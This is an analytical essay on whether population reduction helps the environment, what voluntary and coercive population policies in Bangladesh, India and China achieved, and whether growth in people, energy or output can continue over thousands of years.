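Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, tested how much drastic measures could change the world's population. They started with the 2013 population by single years of age and used survival and birth rates for each age to calculate the next year's population. They repeated this calculation until 2100 under different assumptions.

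| Scenario | 2050, billions | 2100, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Birth and death rates stay as in 2013 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| Death rates halve and fertility falls to 2.0 by 2100 | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| As above, but fertility falls to one child per woman by 2100 | about 8.9 | about 7 |
| One child per woman by 2045, death rates stay as in 2013 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| No births from unintended pregnancies | 8.4 | 7.3 |
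| A catastrophe kills 2 billion people in mid-century | not affected | 8.4 |

A worldwide move to one child per woman by 2100 would make a difference of only about 4 per cent to the population in 2050, and would leave about as many people in 2100 as in 2013. If fertility stayed at that level, the population would fall to half its 2013 size by 2130 and to a quarter by 2158.

Bradshaw and Brook concluded that policies and technologies to reverse rising consumption would bring quicker results than limiting population. Corey Bradshaw also led the 2026 study that put the sustainable population at about 2.5 billion. The two conclusions are compatible, because a much smaller population may be desirable but come too late to help with problems that people must solve by 2050.

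The scenario without unintended births matters most for population control, because it requires no compulsion and reaches nearly the same total in 2100 as the gradual one-child policy. The size of its effect is uncertain. Bradshaw and Brook divided 33 million unplanned births by 208 million pregnancies and so removed 16 per cent of births. The world had only about 135 million births a year at the time, so the true share was nearer a quarter. But many of the women would have had those children later anyway. The first error understates the effect and the second overstates it, and these figures are not enough to tell which is larger.

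### What fewer people would do for the climate

In a much-cited 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Brian O'Neill and colleagues estimated how population change affects emissions. They combined household surveys with a model of energy use and economic growth, which let them include the effects of ageing and the move to cities as well as population size. They found that slower population growth could supply 16 to 29 per cent of the emission cuts needed by 2050. This assumed growth close to the United Nations' low projection, in which women have about half a child fewer than in the medium one. In the model, ageing lowered emissions in some rich regions by up to 20 per cent, because older people work less and the economy grows more slowly.

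Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion. They start with a formula for all the carbon dioxide that people will ever emit:

total = E_h + E₀/(d − g)

Total past and future emissions are E_h + E₀/(d − g), where E_h is past emissions, E₀ is this year's emissions, d is the yearly rate at which emissions per person fall, and g is the population growth rate. If d is 1.8 per cent and population shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year, then d − g is 2 per cent, and future emissions add up to 50 times this year's. Past emissions are also roughly 50 times this year's, so the total is about 100 times this year's emissions.

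If population were constant instead, d − g would be 1.8 per cent and future emissions would rise to about 56 times this year's. The total would be some 5 or 6 per cent higher, or around 200 billion extra tonnes, which would warm the world by about 0.1°C on the usual rule of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. Conversely, an extra 0.2 points of population decline would cut the total by about 4.5 per cent. But a change of 0.2 points is large for a policy, since Budolfson and colleagues calculate that an increase of that size would undo more than 40 per cent of the worldwide fall in birth rates over the past two decades.

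The effect is small because a difference of 0.2 points in growth changes the number of people by only a tenth after 50 years, and by then each person emits much less. This depends on emissions per person falling quickly, though. If they fall by only 1 per cent a year, the same change in growth adds an eighth to total emissions, or nearly 0.3°C of warming.

For a more detailed estimate they adapted DICE, William Nordhaus's economic model of climate change. In their version, unlike the original, the number of workers affects the number of new ideas, and the age structure affects output per person. They compared two futures. In one, population follows the United Nations' projection to 2100 and then shrinks, with 1.66 births per woman. In the other, every country below replacement immediately rises to 2.04 births per woman, and world population stabilises. By 2200 the two futures differ by billions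 of people, but by less than 0.1°C of warming. This result holds on a path where emissions continue for another century and warming eventually passes 4°C.

Income per person is lower in the larger population for some decades, because children consume before they work. Later it is higher, because more workers produce more ideas, and the gain is much greater than the extra climate damage. The income result depends on Jones's theory of ideas and so shares its weaknesses. The temperature result does not depend on that theory, since Budolfson and colleagues assumed that extra people would do nothing to make energy cleaner. They also raise the possibility that people will one day remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. A larger population could then share the cost of cleaning up past emissions, and might even end up with a cooler planet.

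The two estimates conflict less than they appear to. O'Neill and colleagues estimated how much of the cut in annual emissions needed in 2050 slower population growth could provide. Their estimate starts from a time when slower growth had several more decades to take effect and forecasters expected energy to stay much dirtier. Budolfson and colleagues estimated the total effect that accumulates over two centuries. They also assume, as O'Neill's group found, that emissions in any year rise almost in proportion to population. Delay and cheaper clean energy have clearly made lower fertility much less useful as a climate policy today.

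They received a public research grant and money from the Musk Foundation, whose founder campaigns against falling birth rates. But their central calculation is simple enough for anyone to check.

Population matters more for farmland and fresh water, which people cannot stop using. A world of 7 billion in 2100 would need about a third less food than one of 10.4 billion eating the same diet. Bradshaw and Brook projected that the pressure would be greatest in Africa and South Asia, with more than 240 people per square kilometre by 2100 in the two African regions they studied. Those regions have some of the world's highest concentrations of species found nowhere else. *Net benefit of smaller human populations to environmental integrity* reviews studies that link population growth to species loss, pollution and the spread of disease. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it is weak evidence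 of how much fewer births would help.

Higher living standards are a weaker argument for a smaller population. In the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), Kevin Kuruc argues that natural resources limit modern economies only weakly, and less over time, so having more resources per person would make little difference. Stiglitz's formula supports this, since with a resource share of 5 per cent, doubling each person's supply raises output per person by about 3.5 per cent. Kuruc adds that a smaller and older electorate may be less willing to pass long-term environmental laws, but this is a guess about politics and harder to test.

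### What population policies have achieved

The best evidence on voluntary programmes comes from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers regularly visited married women at home in about half of 141 villages and offered a choice of contraceptives, along with care for mothers and children. The other villages had only the ordinary government services. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz (2007) found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in the visited villages, and that the gap lasted until at least 1996. Women in the visited villages were also healthier, and their children were better schooled.

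Births also fell steeply in the comparison villages, so the programme explains only part of the change. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that such programmes have little effect, since differences in how many children women want account for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. He also thought the Matlab programme was too expensive to copy. The demographer John Bongaarts and others replied that many births were unwanted, and that access to contraception spreads the idea of a smaller family as well as the means to have one. A 15 per cent reduction is worthwhile for a programme that women were free to refuse, but in a country with six births per woman it would still leave about five.

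India used compulsion to limit births during the Emergency, from June 1975 to March 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and set sterilisation quotas for officials. Some officials withheld wages, licences, ration cards or housing from people who refused, and the police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors performed about 2.7 million sterilisations in the first year and 8.3 million in the second, up from about 1.4 million the year before the Emergency. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations.

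In two years the campaign sterilised perhaps 8 million more people than the earlier rate would have. If each sterilisation prevented one or two births, the campaign averted 8 to 16 million over the following years, which is less than one year's births in India at the time. The number may be lower, because many of the men already had as many children as they wanted. India's population grew by 24.7 per cent between the 1971 and 1981 censuses, against 24.8 per cent in the previous decade, although falling death rates hide some of the campaign's effect. Gandhi lost the 1977 election, sterilisations dropped below a million the next year, and public distrust damaged the voluntary programme.

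China's one-child policy ran from about 1980 to 2015, and officials credit it with preventing 400 million births. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong (2015) called this a myth. They pointed out that fertility had already dropped from 5.8 births per woman in 1970 to about 2.7 by the end of the decade, and that Thailand and South Korea reached low fertility without such a rule. Daniel Goodkind (2017) objected that their comparison, done correctly, supports a large number of prevented births. He compared China with other countries and estimated that its birth restrictions since the early 1970s had reduced its 2015 population by 360 to 520 million.

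Much of the gap comes from what each side counts. The 1970s campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children also put heavy pressure on couples, so its effect belongs to population control but not to the one-child rule. Nobody can observe China without either policy, so the answer also depends on which country is used for comparison. Even 400 million would be only about 5 per cent of the world's present population, after 35 years of compulsion in a country that held about a fifth of humanity. After the government allowed two children in 2016, births soon began falling again, and fertility was about 1.0 children per woman in 2023, so by then, at least, the rule was no longer what kept families small.

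The costs of China's one-child policy are better documented than its benefits. In 1983 alone, official records show 14 million abortions and 21 million sterilisations, many of them forced. Parents who wanted a son aborted or abandoned girls, and *The mediating role of trust in government* notes that the resulting shortage of women also reduced births in the next generation. India and South Korea also had too few girls, though neither had a one-child rule, so the preference for sons was the deeper cause.

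### Coercion and the voluntary alternative

Opponents of compulsion object that it violates people's control over their own bodies, which a tax on fuel does not. It also falls hardest on people with the least power to resist, while the rich, who use the most resources per person, can often pay the fine. Hardin had an answer in principle, since he wanted coercion that a majority had agreed to. Neither China nor India met that condition, because Chinese citizens had no vote on the rule and Indian voters removed the government when they were able to vote.

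In 1994, 179 governments affirmed in Cairo that couples and individuals have the right to decide freely how many children to have and when. Since then the dispute has moved to voluntary programmes. *Can the International Conference on Population and Development Programme of Action* describes advocates and academics who treat any mention of "population" as code for coercion. It quotes two critics, Senderowicz and Valley, who say that family planners blame fertility for problems caused by overconsumption and inequality. The criticism is fair when programmes have targets, because a health worker with a quota has a reason to push a method on a woman who does not want it. But it is a weak reason to withhold contraception from women who want it.

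A defender of coercion has to show that it prevents a great harm and that milder measures would not. The second claim looks very hard to support today, because most countries have reached low fertility without compulsion and, in Bradshaw and Brook's projections, avoiding unintended births limits population by 2100 almost as much as a gradual one-child policy.

The claim that voluntary measures suffice is weakest where families are largest. African women had about four children each in 2023, and in countries such as Niger many say they want more than that. Contraceptives alone cannot bring such a country to replacement fertility, as Kingsley Davis argued in 1967. Schooling, paid work and lower child mortality may change what parents want. Governments could test this by randomly assigning districts to receive home visits for contraception, extra years of schooling for girls, or both, and then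 tracking births for twenty years. If both together bring fertility close to two children per woman, the last practical argument for compulsion fails. If desired family size hardly changes, Africa's population will grow well beyond present projections, and its farmers will need to raise yields faster than they have so far.

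## Whether growth can continue over thousands of years

Demographers rarely look beyond 2100, and IIASA's scenarios stop at 2300. Over longer periods, even slow growth produces enormous totals. A population growing by 0.1 per cent a year would seem almost constant to the people in it, but after 10,000 years would be about 22,000 times its original size. Writers who make such calculations disagree about what they imply, partly because growth can mean more people, more energy or more of whatever people value.

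### Energy use and waste heat

The physicist Thomas Murphy did the best-known sum of this kind. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), starts from present energy use of about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts) and lets it grow by 2.3 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the past century. At that rate energy use grows about tenfold every hundred years. (An exact factor of ten needs 2.33 per cent.)

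Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Murphy finds the temperature at which the Earth radiates as much as it receives:

T = [(F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

F is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the share of it that the Earth reflects, 29.3 per cent. Waste heat, p, is spread over the same area as the sunlight and is now about 0.14 watts per square metre. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the 33 degrees at the end account for the natural greenhouse effect. Without waste heat, the formula gives 288 kelvins, or 15°C, which is close to the Earth's actual average surface temperature.

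| Years from now | Energy use, terawatts | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.9°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 9°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 65°C |

By this formula, the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water after 417 years, which agrees with Murphy's "just over 400 years". It would probably happen sooner, because a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

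Solar power largely avoids the problem of waste heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But only about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, and energy use would pass that figure after 398 years. In an earlier essay, *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), Murphy calculated that energy use would exceed the output of panels of 20 per cent efficiency covering all the world's land after 275 years.

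Energy demand grew by 1.3 per cent in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, the oceans would boil after about 740 years. At 1 per cent, it would take about 960 years. Balbi and Lingam (2024) apply the same physics to any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants' energy use grows exponentially.

Murphy says the calculation illustrates how absurd the extrapolation is, and that energy growth will stop much sooner. With today's population, each person would be using about 32 megawatts by the time the oceans boiled, as much as several hundred car engines, and it is hard to think of a use for that much power. In the 2011 essay he conceded that energy growth will probably be unnecessary if population stabilises.

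Waste heat is a much looser limit on the number of people. At 15 gigajoules per person a year, which Millward-Hopkins and colleagues thought enough for a decent life, about 4 trillion people could live on Earth before their waste heat warmed it by 1°C. Today's population would take about 620 years to reach that number if it grew by 1 per cent a year, and it would presumably run short of food long before then.

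### The floor under efficiency

People use energy to get services such as light, warmth and travel. If the energy needed for the same amount of each service fell to a tenth every century, people could have ten times as much each century without using more energy. But physics doesn't allow efficiency to keep improving like this indefinitely for any fixed service.

An ordinary kettle needs about 335 kilojoules to heat a litre of water from 20°C to 100°C. A heat pump, which moves heat from the surroundings instead of generating it, could in theory do it with about 39. That is the minimum possible, so technology can reduce the energy needed by at most a factor of about nine. If energy use grows tenfold a century, that reduction would offset about 94 years of growth.

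Other services also require a minimum amount of energy. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), on the blog Do the Math, Murphy calculates that a power station running at 1,500 kelvins could convert at most about 80 per cent of its heat into work, while existing stations convert 30 to 40 per cent. Refrigerators are within a factor of three of their efficiency limit, and by 2022 he put the best white lamps within a factor of three of theirs. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient.

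Large efficiency gains in small uses of energy save little overall. If direct heating takes a tenth of a country's energy and perfect heat pumps cut that tenfold, the country saves only 9 per cent. Murphy expects efficiency across the whole economy to improve by about a factor of two, which would take 70 years at 1 per cent a year. His estimate is probably too low, because solar panels and electric cars avoid much of the heat that fuel-burning engines waste. He accepts that others may prefer a factor of three or four, but points out that this would only change when the gains run out.

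The minimum energy requirement applies to a particular service, and people may accept a substitute with a lower minimum. A video call has a far lower minimum than a flight to the same meeting, and Murphy agrees that online news and banking have saved a great deal. But everybody still has to eat, wash and keep warm. Once technology has cut the energy for these needs to the minimum, 1 per cent more people need 1 per cent more energy for them, and no invention can offset the increase.

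### Settling other worlds

People might expand beyond Earth. The Sun gives out about 21 trillion times as much power as people now use. At present energy use per person, that is enough for a population growing by 1 per cent a year for about 3,100 years. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that the reachable part of the universe could support a very large population living happy lives. Expanding into space would therefore greatly raise the limit on growth, but steady growth still could not continue indefinitely.

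Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years of expansion at light speed c, settlers can have reached at most a sphere of radius ct. Its volume is

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

and the yearly growth rate of that volume is 3/t. The speed cancels out, so slower ships settle a smaller region that grows at the same percentage rate.

| Years of expansion | Fastest growth of the settled region | Years for it to double |
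|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% a year | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% a year | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% a year | 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% a year | 26,000 |

A reader commenting on the economics website Econlib (2009) argued against the hope of endless growth. Any steady rate of population growth, however low, eventually exceeds 3/t, the growth rate of a region whose volume increases with the cube of time t. From then on, resources per person fall. For population growth of 0.1 per cent a year, this happens after 3,000 years. Between year 3,000 and year 10,000, the region grows 37-fold and the population about 1,090-fold, so each person is left with about a thirtieth as much.

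Cubic growth is itself an optimistic assumption, because most stars in the Milky Way lie in a disc roughly a thousand light-years thick. Once settlers have filled its thickness, they can spread only sideways, and their territory can grow only at a rate of 2/t. They might also learn to get more out of each star, but a population growing by 0.1 per cent a year would use up a thousandfold gain in about 6,900 years.

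Hardin (1959), in *Interstellar migration and the population problem*, asked whether emigration could relieve overpopulation on Earth. At the speed of the Moon rockets then planned, the trip to the nearest star would take 129,000 years, so he used the most optimistic estimate he could find, 350 years. He based the cost on a nuclear submarine, which weighed about 30 tons for each crew member. At 50 dollars a pound, a spaceship of similar build would cost 3 million dollars a passenger.

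The United States was adding 3 million people a year, and sending that many away each year would have cost 9 trillion dollars, twenty times the national income. Removing a single day's growth in world population would have cost 369 billion dollars, and to pay for it Americans would have had to live on 18 per cent of their income for a year.

Hardin's argument about cost could fail in time, because an economy growing by 3 per cent a year becomes twenty times larger in about a century, and rockets get cheaper. His other arguments do not depend on cost. If the Earth exported all its population growth, at the rate of 1.7 per cent a year when he wrote, the ships would be carrying six times the Earth's population by the time the first one arrived. For ten generations, people on board could have children only to replace those who had died, so a family that emigrated to escape population control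 would face a much stricter form of it.

He added that the people willing to accept those rules would leave, while those who refused would stay behind and have large families. His argument depends on children inheriting their parents' attitude to family size, and the evidence for that is modest.

### Value without more matter

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extended the argument to the whole economy in *Limits to growth* (2009). He supposed that world output keeps doubling every fifteen years, which would make it 10²⁰⁰ times as large after 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or fewer people who were proportionally richer. Doubling every fifteen years means growth of 4.7 per cent a year, which is faster than the world economy now grows. At 3 per cent, output would still grow by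 a factor of about 10¹²⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib that "Economics is about value, not matter." He saw no reason why growth should not continue inside virtual worlds if people come to regard them as a good substitute for real ones. When Hanson replied by citing the number of atoms, Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one superb virtual reality machine. In *Robin's Atoms*, he asked why that person, a god inside the machine, should not count as infinitely richer than we are. Crawford reaches a similar view in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* by drawing on Simon's argument that knowledge creates resources.

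In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, grants that the value of output could in theory grow by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, but thinks it wildly unlikely. Output would then equal several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. A single experience could supply all of that if people valued it at 10⁷¹ times the world's present yearly output. Someone who judged gambles purely by their average result would then accept almost certain death in exchange for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having that experience.

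To be as favourable to continued growth as he can, Karnofsky then assumes that the best second of your life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a whole year of such seconds. He writes that growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that total in 9,150 years, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, and the correct figure is about 9,000. For growth to continue for about 1,200 more years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better.

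Karnofsky's argument is persuasive about what people could value, but less so about growth as statisticians measure it. Statisticians compare each year's goods with the previous year's and multiply the yearly changes together. Ten thousand improvements of 2 per cent, each liked a little better than the last, would multiply measured output by 10⁸⁶, yet perhaps nobody would take Karnofsky's gamble. He avoids this problem by assuming that the 2 per cent is growth in whatever matters to people, and on that assumption he is very probably right. If growth means only the official statistic, nobody can say where it has to stop.

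Murphy argues that if the economy kept growing without using more physical resources, their prices would become absurdly low. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources whose supply has stopped growing, and the economy as a whole still grows tenfold each century. The physical share falls to 5 per cent after a hundred years and 0.5 per cent after two hundred. Food and energy would then cost next to nothing, which Murphy finds absurd because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price.

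Yet in rich countries food has already fallen from most of a family's budget to a small part of it, and farmers there still earn a living because each one feeds so many people. Higher incomes need not make food expensive if the population is constant and well fed, since people who have enough to eat don't want much more. If the population keeps growing while the harvest does not, people have to bid against one another for food, and the price rises as Murphy expects. His argument is therefore much stronger against population growth than against income growth.

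The same is true of Caplan's reply, which imagines a universe with only one inhabitant. Better virtual worlds could make that person richer without using any more atoms, but a second person would need a body, food and a machine. A human body contains about 10²⁸ atoms, so the galaxy could not hold more than 10⁴² people, even if every atom in it were part of a human body. If today's population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach that number in about 7,400 years, ignoring the limit on travel.

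### Whether growth has to be controlled

Population growth must therefore end. Hardin argued in 1968 that societies must limit births by compulsion, but that does not follow from the fact that growth must end. As Ehrlich said, growth can end through fewer births or more deaths, and physics does not determine which. Population hardly grew for most of prehistory, without a world population policy, presumably mainly because many people died young. In the past sixty years growth has slowed because people chose smaller families.

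Hanson expects incomes to fall once the economy grows more slowly than population could feasibly grow. But population may grow more slowly than it could. Women could have six or more children each, as many once did, yet they now average 2.3 while incomes rise. Hanson would be right only if people went back to having about as many children as they can support.

Over thousands of years, though, there is very little room for free choice about family size. After 10,000 years of expansion at the speed of light, a population can grow by only 0.03 per cent a year without getting poorer. With thirty years between generations, that allows about 2.12 births per woman instead of 2.10. An average of 1.6 could not last either, since a population of 8.3 billion would die out in about 2,500 years. To survive, a population must keep births very close to replacement, and something has to correct them when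 they drift. This could be a policy, but cheap land and empty houses might also encourage births, and crowding might discourage them.

Free choice could fail to limit population if a few groups, such as the Amish, keep having large families and pass the habit on. A limit that left out even one such group would not last, because the group would eventually outnumber everyone else. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online discussion in which Hanson took part, lists ways to avoid this. A world government could limit births everywhere, or nations could limit their own and defend their borders. New ideas might also keep drawing people away from having children. Hanson replied that strong borders would protect incomes only in the countries that had them. Another participant pointed out that the cells of a healthy body stop dividing long before food runs out, because signals stop them and the immune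 system kills most of those that keep dividing anyway.

Minds that can be copied would make the problem urgent. Hanson includes computer emulations of human brains among the ways people might one day multiply much faster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that such minds could increase exponentially until some other resource ran short, and that competition could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for humans to survive on. Digital minds' claims on public support could then grow without limit. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that a universal safety net that included digital minds would need rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas one for humans alone would need them only in the very long run. People living virtually would still face a choice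 between numbers and comfort because, as another reader on Econlib noted, the same computers can run either more minds or richer worlds for existing minds.

For ordinary human populations, the best reason to act before a limit comes into view is the delay between causing damage and noticing it. Murphy recalls that in the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth*, doubling the available resources and adding strict recycling and pollution control still led to collapse. Only capping industrial output and matching births to deaths from 1975 prevented it. In the models, the delay in noticing damage lasted decades and caused the overshoot.

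The faster a population grows, the more a slow response to a limit matters. If people take fifty years to respond, a population growing by 1 per cent a year will be 64 per cent over the limit by then, while one growing by 0.03 per cent will be 1.5 per cent over. An essay in The New Atlantis calls it a tautology that growth can't continue forever on a finite planet, and says this reveals little about what happens before growth ends. That seems right about the next century. Murphy also urges people to abandon growth as soon as possible, but his reason is the damage they are already doing to ecosystems, and the argument about boiling oceans doesn't strengthen that case.
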